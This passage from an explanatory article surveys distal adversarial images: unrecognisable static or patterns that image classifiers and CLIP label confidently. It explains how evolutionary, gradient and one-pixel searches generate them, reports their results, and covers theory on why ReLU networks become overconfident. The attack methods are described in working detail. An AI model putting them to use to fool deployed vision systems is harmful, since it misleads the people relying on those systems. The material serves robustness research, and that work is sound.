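# Distal transfer and adversarial images without a perturbation bound

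## What is a distal adversarial example?

A distal adversarial example, or distal image, is an image that a classifier labels confidently even though it resembles nothing in the classifier's training data and people can't recognize anything in it. Many look like television static, others like abstract patterns. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) presented the best-known early examples, including static that a neural network labelled as a lion with near certainty. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on two later designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and both gave confident labels to meaningless images. Distal transfer occurs when a distal image made using one model gets the same label from another model that wasn't used to make it.

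### Classifiers and the attacks on them

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. Two datasets supply most of the lists in this literature: MNIST, which holds small images of handwritten digits in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

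$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, and $p_i$ is the classifier's confidence in that class. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give confidences of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is the class with the highest confidence. The confidences always add up to one across the listed classes, so unless the designers added a "none of these" class, every image gets one of those labels, whatever it shows. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same confidences as 2, 1 and 0.

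Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels instead. This gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the network's confidence in a chosen class, and the attacker repeatedly changes the pixels by small amounts in that direction.

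That requires access to the network's internals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may still be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. The term "black-box" therefore covers attackers with very different levels of access. The attack that Gupta and colleagues designed needs no gradients, but it reads the model's output up to 50,000 times for each image. An attacker who relies on transfer may be unable to query the model at all.

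Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the model assigns any label other than "cat". A targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, such as "dog". This label is called the target class.

An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model usually relies on transfer. They make the image on a source model that they can inspect, then try it on the victim. (Papers often call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.) Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that models with different architectures, or with separate training sets, often misclassify the same adversarial image and often assign it the same wrong class.

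### The usual attack, and what its bound is for

Most of this research starts from a photograph that the classifier gets right and changes it slightly. Let $x$ be the photograph, with its $n$ pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let $y$ be its true label, and let $F$ be the function from images to labels. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$F(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

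For a targeted attack with target class $t$, the first condition becomes $F(x+\delta) = t$. The last condition only keeps the result a valid image. The middle one, the norm bound, limits how far the attacker may move the image from the original. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists the three measures of distance in common use: $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common bound on ImageNet is $\varepsilon = 16/255$ in $L_\infty$, or 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

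A very small budget can be enough to change a network's label. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. On one ImageNet photograph, a shift of 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's label, although the two versions look identical to a person.

The bound is often presented as a way to keep the change hard to notice, but it also preserves the correct label, which matters more here. Nobody can call a model's label wrong without knowing the true one. A person has already labeled the test photograph, and if the change is small enough, that label still holds and nobody has to check the altered image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, point out that earlier work could assume the true label stayed the same. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues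 (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, averaged each of their main ImageNet results over 75,000 attacks, far too many to check by eye.

The bound is a crude stand-in for human perception. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of sliding a whole image sideways by one pixel. A viewer would hardly notice, but for most images the change is large in any of these norms. Conversely, of two images at the same $L_2$ distance from an original, one can look nearly untouched and the other badly damaged. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the bound is a simple way to guarantee that the label still holds, but it also rules out many changes that would have left the label alone. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) accepts the norm ball, the set of all images within $\varepsilon$ of the original, as a convenience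 for basic research, but warns that it "is not the real game".

### Without the bound

Without a perturbation bound, an adversarial image no longer inherits its true label from an original image, and what replaces that label depends on the kind of image. Song and colleagues define an oracle $o$, in practice a group of people, that gives the true label of any image in its domain $\mathcal{O}$, the set of images that look legitimate to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image in $\mathcal{O}$ that the classifier labels differently from the oracle. This definition includes bounded attacks as a special case but excludes distal images, which lie outside $\mathcal{O}$.

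That leaves three kinds of image to keep apart:

- Heavily edited photographs that keep their label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes large, visible changes that mislead the model but do not interfere with normal viewing. An attacker might recolour a background wall or alter the texture of an object.
- Recognisable images generated from scratch. Song and colleagues use the example of a stop sign that someone manufactures to be adversarial. It need not copy any existing sign, and the font and size can differ, so long as people still read it as a stop sign. There is no original photograph to compare it with.
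- Distal images, which have no true label.

Papers define the recognisable kinds differently. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) has one of the stricter definitions. People must give the edited image the same label as the original, the model must give it a different one, and people's average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a set tolerance of their rating for untouched images. This definition requires an original, so it excludes images generated from scratch, as *SCOOTER* acknowledges. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) has a looser definition that includes any image with a recognisable class, however unrealistic.

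All of them need human judgement to determine the label, which the bound used to guarantee. Song and colleagues paid five online workers to label each generated image, or choose "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or fitted no class, and took the majority vote. A majority for "N/A" meant the attack had failed, whereas for a distal image "N/A" would be the expected answer.

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they may submit. The most constrained attacker must keep a given image indistinguishable from the original, while the least constrained may submit anything. Edited photographs fall under the "content-preserving" category. An image generated from scratch suits an attacker who must deliver some particular content or avoid looking suspicious. Only the unconstrained attacker can use distal images.

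### When is the classifier wrong?

A model makes an error on a recognisable image when it outputs something other than what people see, such as when people see a stop sign and the model gives another label. This definition ignores the model's confidence, but some tests take it into account. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a contest in which every valid image is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. A model may abstain by giving a low-confidence answer, but a single confident mistake counts as a broken defence.

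Any confident classification of a distal image is an error, whichever class the model names, because the image has no correct class. Merely giving the image a label is not an error, since softmax puts some class first for every input. Goodfellow and colleagues would prefer a nearly uniform output for such inputs, about 10% for each class on MNIST and 0.1% for each on ImageNet. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, want the same because they suppose that people would spread their answers evenly over the classes if the image were unrecognisable, though they did not measure this.

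Papers differ on how much confidence is too much. Goodfellow and colleagues count any confidence above 0.5 as an error. Schott and colleagues optimise their distal images until confidence in the chosen class reaches 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues report a headline figure of 99.99%. Success rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Researchers usually ask for a particular target class because, with a threshold of 0.5, a network can label even random noise confidently. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to an MNIST network, with no optimisation, and it gave a confident label to 98.35% of them. Getting a chosen label this way is harder, since 45.3% of the false positives were labelled as the digit 5 and none as an 8.

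In transfer tests, Inkawhich and colleagues score a distal image by how often the victim model ranks the target class first or in its top five. A victim that ranks the target class first with only 3% confidence therefore counts as a success for the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues would not count it as an error, because no class exceeds 50% confidence. Rank is still informative, since a random guess among 1,000 classes would hit the target only 0.1% of the time, but it measures agreement between the source and victim models, not the victim's overconfidence.

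Distal images also need a human check, to confirm that the picture does *not* show the target class. If an attacker optimises noise towards "airplane" and ends up with a passable drawing of an airplane, the classifier is right. Goodfellow and colleagues published their "airplane" images for this reason. Some images are partly recognisable. Several of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues produced contain hints of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". They report that a person would not come up with the label unprompted, but can often see the reason for it once told. The claim that an image shows nothing recognisable is therefore safest for images that look like pure static.

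### Where the names come from

The oldest name is "rubbish class". Goodfellow and colleagues use it in an appendix from December 2014 for degenerate inputs that a person would not place in any of the training categories. They treat the idea as established, with a traditional remedy (an extra output for rubbish), and credit Nguyen and colleagues with making it popular again in computer vision. The term is broader than "distal image" because it covers any meaningless input, including random noise that nobody designed and that the classifier may handle well.

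Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper first appeared that same month, called their pictures "fooling images". Much of the field still uses this term, and Gupta and colleagues use it throughout.

Schott and colleagues introduced the term "distal adversarials" in 2018 as another name for the same unrecognisable images. Their paper also studies minimal perturbations, the smallest changes that flip the label of a real digit. The word "distal" marks the contrast, because distal images are far from every real image, while a minimally perturbed image is very close to one. A distal image is a special case of an out-of-distribution input, which is any input unlike the training data. A photograph of a teapot is out of distribution for a digit classifier, but it is not distal, because people can recognise it.

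In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues titled a short subsection "Distal transfers". They started from random noise, removed the limit on $\varepsilon$, optimised each image towards a random target class on a ResNet-50, and tested the resulting images on two other networks.

"Distal" describes the image, not the difference between the two models, so a distal transfer can take place between two nearly identical models. All the networks in that experiment had learned from the same ImageNet photographs and shared the same 1,000 classes. The paper also tests transfer between models with different training data, but under a separate heading and with perturbed photographs instead of distal images.

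## How is an image that shows nothing made to score as a chosen class?

To make a distal image, an attacker picks a target class, starts from noise or a blank canvas, and keeps changes that raise the classifier's confidence in that class. They can choose the changes by following the gradient, evolving a collection of images, or trying random pixels one at a time. None of these methods requires the image to look like the target class, and the result usually doesn't.

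### An example with 10,000 pixels

A very simple classifier shows how much the attacker gains when the norm bound disappears. Suppose it has two classes, A and B, and takes in a 100-by-100 image with pixel values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get the gap between the two scores:

$$g(x) = z_A - z_B = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i$$

Half of the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, in no particular arrangement. With two classes, softmax gives a confidence in A of $1/(1+e^{-g})$. On a mid-grey image, where every pixel is 0.5, the positive and negative terms cancel, so the gap $g$ is 0 and the confidence is 50%.

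The attacker pushes the image towards A by brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative one. A norm bound of 8/255 lets each pixel move by about 0.031, so the gap grows by 10,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 3.1, and the confidence in A rises to 96%. Without a bound, each pixel can move by 0.5, all the way to black or white. The gap then grows by 50, and the confidence is within about 2 × 10⁻²² of 1.

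The finished image is black-and-white static because the weights have no pattern. Ordinary static, in which each pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, typically gives a gap of only about 0.3 above or below zero, or a confidence of about 57% in one class or the other. The attacker's static looks just as meaningless, but every pixel in it moves the gap toward the chosen class.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain small adversarial perturbations the same way, as many tiny effects adding up in a roughly linear model, and they extend this explanation to rubbish-class images. They also reject the idea that such images are mainly a problem for deep networks. The example is consistent with this, since its classifier has no depth.

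### Following the gradient

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of weights to read off. The attacker therefore has to recompute the gradient after every small step. A typical update is

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_k + \alpha \, \nabla_x \log p_t(x_k)\big),$$

where $t$ is the target class, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps the pixel values valid. With softmax, the gradient works out as

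$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \nabla_x z_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j.$$

Each step raises the target class's score and lowers the scores of the other classes that currently have the highest confidence, because those classes have the most weight in the sum.

Schott and colleagues made their distal images on MNIST this way, starting from random noise and climbing to a confidence of 0.9. The method worked on a standard convolutional network and on one trained to resist small perturbations, but it failed on their own classifier, which models what each digit looks like.

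Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of search on AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 trained on ImageNet. They started from the average of the ImageNet images plus noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step out of 255, and continued until the confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. Different draws of the starting noise led to visibly different images for the same class, so each class has many such images.

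### Evolution

The main experiments by Nguyen and colleagues needed no gradients, only the network's confidences, because they used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. It works as follows:

1. Keep an archive with one champion for each class, the image with the highest confidence in that class so far.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random and mutate it.
3. Run the classifier on the mutated image to get its confidence in every class.
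4. Wherever the new image beats a champion, put it in that champion's place.

On ImageNet, each new image is scored on all 1,000 classes and kept as the best image for any class where it beats the current one. An image that was first kept for one class can therefore have descendants that score highest for another. Nguyen and colleagues found such related images in their results. In one run, the best images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, as did those for three kinds of toy dog.

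How the algorithm stores an image makes a large difference. With *direct encoding*, it stores the pixel values. An ImageNet-sized color image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, which all start as random noise. Each value initially has a 10% chance of mutating, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. An early mutation changes about 20,000 values at once, while one at generation 10,000 changes about 19. Large random changes are an inefficient way to raise the class score. In the linear classifier above, about half of the changed pixels would move the wrong way and cancel most of the gain.

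The other encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that draws the image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour. Its nodes apply simple functions, such as Gaussians and sines, that produce regular patterns. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a Gaussian makes the image symmetric from left to right, and passing it through a sine makes the image repeat. The networks start with no hidden nodes and gain them over time. Mutations alter their nodes, connections and weights, so one mutation can change the whole image in a coordinated way.

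On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% over the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet was about as confident in the typical CPPN image as in real photographs that it labels correctly, for which its median confidence is 86.7%.

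The CPPN images tend to share features with their assigned classes. On MNIST, the ones labelled "1" tend to have vertical bars, and the ones labelled "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Many of the ImageNet images repeat a motif. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. A real object rarely has its parts repeated across the whole picture, but such repetition evidently doesn't lower AlexNet's confidence much.

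CPPNs can produce recognisable images. On the website PicBreeder, people evolved CPPN images by picking the ones they liked, and some of the results look like familiar objects to people and are labelled as those objects by AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their own search would produce recognisable images too.

Their search did worst on cats and dogs. They suggest two possible reasons, which the experiment can't separate. One is that ImageNet has so many cat and dog photographs that the network learned those classes better. The other is that, because of softmax, an image gets high confidence as a Japanese spaniel only if its score for that class is well above its scores for the Blenheim spaniel and every other similar breed.

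### One pixel at a time

The most recent of these methods is also the simplest. Gupta and colleagues call it SPOOF, and it keeps only one image for each target class:

1. Start with a black canvas.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels.
3. Set that channel to a random value between 0 and 1.
4. Run the classifier. If the confidence in the target class went up, keep the change; otherwise undo it.
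5. Repeat for a fixed number of queries, 50,000 by default on ImageNet.

On the linear classifier above, this search would reach 99% confidence in A after about 2,000 queries and change about 9% of the pixels. Roughly half of the early attempts would hit a pixel with a positive weight and succeed. The attacker must read the exact confidence in the target class at every step, even when it is tiny and another class ranks first. The search would not work on a system that returned only its top label, because the attacker could not see whether a change had slightly raised that confidence.

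Gupta and colleagues compared SPOOF with their own reimplementation of both evolutionary methods, first with the original settings and then with many more queries. The last three columns give the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Method | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
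| Direct encoding, original settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

In the AlexNet column, direct encoding with the original settings did about as badly as Nguyen and colleagues had reported in 2014. With about six times as many queries, its median rose from 26% to nearly 100%. The earlier failure was therefore largely due to too few queries, not to any special resistance to static in AlexNet. CPPNs still have the advantage when queries are scarce, at least on the two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

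ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool with static. Direct encoding reached 95% on it even with the original settings, and SPOOF reached that level after about 13,700 queries. ResNet-50 was the most resistant to the evolutionary methods.

SPOOF's images are mostly empty, with scattered dots on a black background. It changed 2.35% of the pixels on AlexNet, 1.25% on ResNet-50 and 3.62% on ViT-B/16. The images are sparse partly because each query modifies only one of the input's 150,528 colour values, so 50,000 queries can alter at most a third of them. Still, it is striking that so few dots are enough to fool the networks. Gupta and colleagues note that an earlier method for making sparse fooling images worked on smaller datasets but failed on ImageNet.

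The medians make SPOOF look more uniform than it was. A minority of classes stayed far below the rest, which lowered its mean confidence to 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50. Only ViT-B/16 had a mean (99.41%) close to its median. On AlexNet, direct encoding with the same number of queries had a much higher mean, 93.76%. SPOOF's clearest gain in confidence was on ResNet-50. It was also faster. On AlexNet, it took 0.2 hours for all 1,000 classes, compared with 1.9 hours for direct encoding and 74 hours for CPPNs with the same number of queries.

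Gupta and colleagues also report success rates, the share of classes fooled, of 89% on AlexNet, 96% on ResNet-50 and 100% on ViT-B/16. Success by this measure does not require high confidence. Direct encoding with its original settings succeeded on 65% of AlexNet classes, with a median confidence of only 26%.

SPOOF worked best from a black canvas, somewhat more slowly from a white one, and worst from random noise. With random noise, ResNet-50 was again the most resistant model and ViT-B/16 the least. On MNIST, SPOOF reached 99.68% confidence on a small convolutional network, but it had to change 21% of the pixels.

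### Starting from a photograph

An attacker can also begin with a real photograph and destroy it while keeping its label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, turns the usual norm bound around. The altered image $x'$ must be at least a certain distance from the original, and the classifier must still give the original label $y$:

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \geq \varepsilon, \qquad F(x') = y.$$

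Each step follows the gradient to keep the confidence in $y$ high. If the image is closer than $\varepsilon$ to the original, the algorithm pushes it back out to that distance. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. At the largest distance, 16, the typical colour value had changed by about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the photographs had become coloured noise. ResNet-18 still assigned the original label with a confidence of about 1.0, as did ResNet-152 on ImageNet photographs.

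Borji then asked five people to name what they saw, with "cannot tell" as an option. They were right 85% of the time on the untouched photographs, which are small and blurry, and 8% of the time at the largest distance, though the second figure is based on only 12 judgements. They were right 5% of the time when Borji instead added random noise of the same size, so the attack hides the object from people about as well as noise does, but unlike noise it keeps the classifier confident.

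However, these images seem to keep some trace of the original photograph, even though people can rarely use it. VGG-11, a second network that wasn't used to make them, gave the original label to 48.5% of the most heavily altered ones, when guessing would give 10%. With plain noise of the same size, the figure was only 14.5%. Images made by searching from a black canvas have no such trace, because the search doesn't start from a photograph.

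### Newer models

ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, so SPOOF's results do not show how current models behave. Researchers have also fooled CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well an image matches a caption. The score is a cosine similarity, typically only about 0.3 even for a well-matched pair. CLIP scores each caption separately, so a high score for one doesn't lower the others as it would with softmax, and a single image can fool the model on many captions.

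Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, did this by starting from a random image and using gradients to solve

$$\max_x \; \min_{c \in C} \; s(x, c),$$

where $C$ is the set of target captions and $s$ is the similarity. At each step, the search improves whichever caption currently has the lowest score, so it can't do well on a few captions and neglect the rest. With the titles of ten famous paintings as captions, one image scored 0.54 or 0.55 on every title. The paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. In a second experiment, a single unrecognisable image targeted 25 ImageNet classes and outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs from those classes. It even beat 87.3% of the photographs, on average, in the 975 classes that it had not targeted.

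Freiberger and colleagues also made a version that needs no gradients. They considered pixel space too large for an evolutionary search, so they evolved short codes and turned them into images with the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. After 50,000 rounds of about 28 candidates each, or 1.4 million queries, the best image outscored 97.92% of the photographs. SPOOF has since shown that a simple search directly over pixels can work on ImageNet classifiers with far fewer queries per class. However, each search targets only one class, and Gupta and colleagues did not try the method on CLIP.

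BLIP and SigLIP, two newer relatives of CLIP, were also vulnerable. But Freiberger and colleagues attacked them with a bounded method, which starts from a photograph and changes each pixel by at most 15 steps out of 255. The resulting images still resemble the photograph, so the attacks' success is weak evidence about distal images.

### How the same search can produce a picture

Regularisation, which changes gradient ascent to favour simple or natural-looking images, can turn its output from static into something recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues tried several kinds on AlexNet. In the first, they shrank the image's difference from the ImageNet average by 1% at every step, so a pixel could stay far from the average only if the gradient kept pushing it there. The mean confidence was still 98.6%, and the images showed more of the target class. They then combined weaker shrinking with a slight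 blur after each step, and reset the faintest fifth of the pixels. With smaller steps and a stronger blur, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures became clearer.

To see how a blur affects the attack on the linear classifier, suppose the attacker can only change the image in blocks of 10 by 10 pixels. The weights inside each block mostly cancel, so the largest gap the attacker can reach falls from 50 to about 4. That still gives 98% confidence, so the attack works without fine detail, but with a much smaller margin than static had. In a trained network, broad shapes also carry real information about the class, and a search that can't rely on fine detail is more likely to use them.

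Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, took this much further. They build the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to the full 224 by 224:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is a layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels, which is enlarged to full size before being added to the others. The tanh function squeezes the total so that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once to raise the image's CLIP similarity to a caption.

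This construction changes which images the search reaches first, although the full-resolution layer can still hold any pattern of noise. The gradient for one pixel in a coarse layer is roughly the sum of the gradients for all the image pixels it covers. Those gradients cancel where they point in random directions and add up where they agree, so broad areas of consistent colour form quickly.

Fort and Whitaker also shift the image at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction and add fresh noise before every evaluation. In the linear example, moving the finished static sideways by one pixel would break the match between pixels and weights, and the gap would drop from 50 to about half a point above or below zero. The image has to keep scoring well after such shifts, which rules out static that works in only one position.

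They compared three versions of the search. Optimising the raw pixels gave noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and two more CLIP models produced some structure, but no coherent scene. Adding the layers as well produced a recognisable picture. The method needs 100 steps and no training. They report that neither the layers nor the shifts and noise are enough alone, and that the extra models help only marginally. As in photographs, the power in these pictures falls off with roughly the square of the spatial frequency, so fine detail is much weaker than broad structure, whereas in static all frequencies are about equally strong.

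This result makes it hard to argue that a network responds to static because it has learned nothing about what objects look like. A search guided by the same model can produce static or a picture of a volcano, depending on how the search represents the image. However, the evidence for the pictures' quality is mostly examples, and quality varied between runs and captions. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge having no complete theory of why the layers work so well.

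The method doesn't always produce images that people can recognise. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a 2025 model that takes in both text and images. They started from a grey square and optimised it until the model's internal representation of the image resembled its representation of a word, such as "Jupiter". Then they asked GPT-5 what the image showed. When the question named the category, GPT-5 identified more than half of the animals, even for images that matched only the first layer of Gemma's language model. Wybitul and colleagues caution that people would not easily recognise many of the images GPT-5 recognised. Some contained written words instead of a picture of the thing. GPT-5 also had to guess, and it reliably identified only animals when the question left out the category, so its answers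 are much weaker than a confident label.

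## Why is a classifier confident about images far from its training data?

A theorem guarantees that one common family of networks will be highly confident far from the training data, but it applies less well to real images than it first appears to. The other explanations rest mostly on experiments, and only some predict that the same image will fool two models.

### A theorem about ReLU networks

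A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, use it throughout. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network assign nearly 100% confidence to some class.

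The proof relies on each unit being either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies the pixels by fixed weights and adds constants, which makes it an *affine* function. The patterns of on and off units divide the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within one region, the score for class $k$ is

$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where the weights $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ are specific to that region. The argument then goes as follows:

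1. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray that starts at the origin (a black image) and passes through $x$.
2. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them for good.
3. From then on, the score for class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, which changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The class with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead of the others.
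4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the confidence in that class tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in the same region. If the two leading classes had identical weights, the gap between their scores would stop growing and confidence would stay split between them. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network. The theorem holds for "almost any" direction because there are rare directions in which two classes tie exactly.

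Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is $0.5\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the confidence in the leading class is 62%. At $\alpha = 10$, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, but the confidence then reaches the same level at a larger $\alpha$. With a temperature of 10, it reaches 99.3% at $\alpha = 100$.

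### A classifier that does become uncertain

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave very differently. They compare the image with stored training images $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|_2^2}$$

Each term shrinks toward zero as the image moves away from $x_l$, at a rate set by $\gamma$. When the image is far from all the training images, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives every class about the same confidence.

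Hein and colleagues also proved how far is far enough. With $K$ classes, every confidence is within $\eta$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training image satisfies

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\eta)}\right),$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. For example, with ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, any image at an $L_2$ distance of 2.7 or more from the training data gets between 9% and 11% for every class.

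The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested did not confidently label any of their noise samples, but its average confidence on ordinary test digits was only 60.6%. An RBF unit responds only near one point, so it generalises poorly to digits that are shifted or drawn differently. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks built from similar units, but the ones that resisted adversarial perturbations had high error even on their training data. Hein and colleagues called finding neural networks with the same guarantee an important open problem.

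### Pixels can't grow without limit

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values stop at 1. If the brightest value in an image is 0.8, an attacker can multiply the image by at most 1.25, which raises the confidence in the two-class example from 62% to only 65%. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It better suits inputs such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies it to disease forecasts and finds that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the data.

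Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains when the images are valid. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, and 98.7% to 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset, still got more than 95% confidence. However, these images are no longer ordinary noise, because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it at 1 sets about 88% of the values to full brightness. The result shows that scaling can produce valid images with high confidence, but the theorem doesn't explain why the confidence stays high after clipping.

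The valid range also matters for the noise test by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an MNIST network was nearly always confident. They drew the noise from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the values were below 0 or above 1. Hein and colleagues used blurred noise that stayed between 0 and 1, and found lower confidence, with an average for the top class of 46% on MNIST and 83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99% and 95% on real test images. But when they used gradients to change each noise value by up to 0.3, the average rose to 100% on both datasets, so for valid images the gradient search matters more than distance from the data.

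### Transformers and normalisation

Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 differ from the networks in the theorem in two ways. One is that they use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that results about ReLU do not automatically extend to smooth functions. When they trained a GELU network to predict a number, its error grew without limit on both sides of the data, even though a single GELU unit keeps growing in one direction and flattens out in the other.

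The more important difference is layer normalisation. This step subtracts the average from a list of numbers inside the network and divides by their standard deviation, so the result has about the same overall size however large the input was. When a network normalises just before computing the scores, as ViT-B/16 does, the scores can't grow without limit.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses trained networks of infinite width, a standard idealisation that makes training mathematically tractable. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit away from the data. With one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the expected output is bounded for every input. The same difference appeared in small real networks, where ordinary ones continued the trend at the edge of the data and normalised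 ones levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training works, since the paper also shows that some weights fit the data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

Their theorem is about networks that predict a number, and a limit on scores is a weak limit on confidence. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and every other class scores 12 below the winner. The confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 999\,e^{-12}} \approx 99.4\%.$$

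A classifier that is 99% confident about real photographs must be able to produce gaps of roughly this size, and the bound also allows them on static. ViT-B/16's bounded scores are therefore consistent with its being the easiest of the three networks for SPOOF to fool.

Normalisation may still help a transformer to lower its confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports removing the normalisation layers from GPT-2, a language model. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.02 or less to 0.034, and the model became overconfident. Certain neurons that normally adjust its confidence lost their effect because they work through the normalisation. These results come from ordinary text, so they are weak evidence about images that an attacker has optimised.

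### Unfamiliar images usually lower confidence

If distance from the training data were enough to cause high confidence, networks should be more confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. They are usually less confident. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain this using the features in a network's last layer before the scores. If $h$ is the list of features and $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$, then, ignoring constants,

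$$z_k = w_k \cdot h = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k,$$

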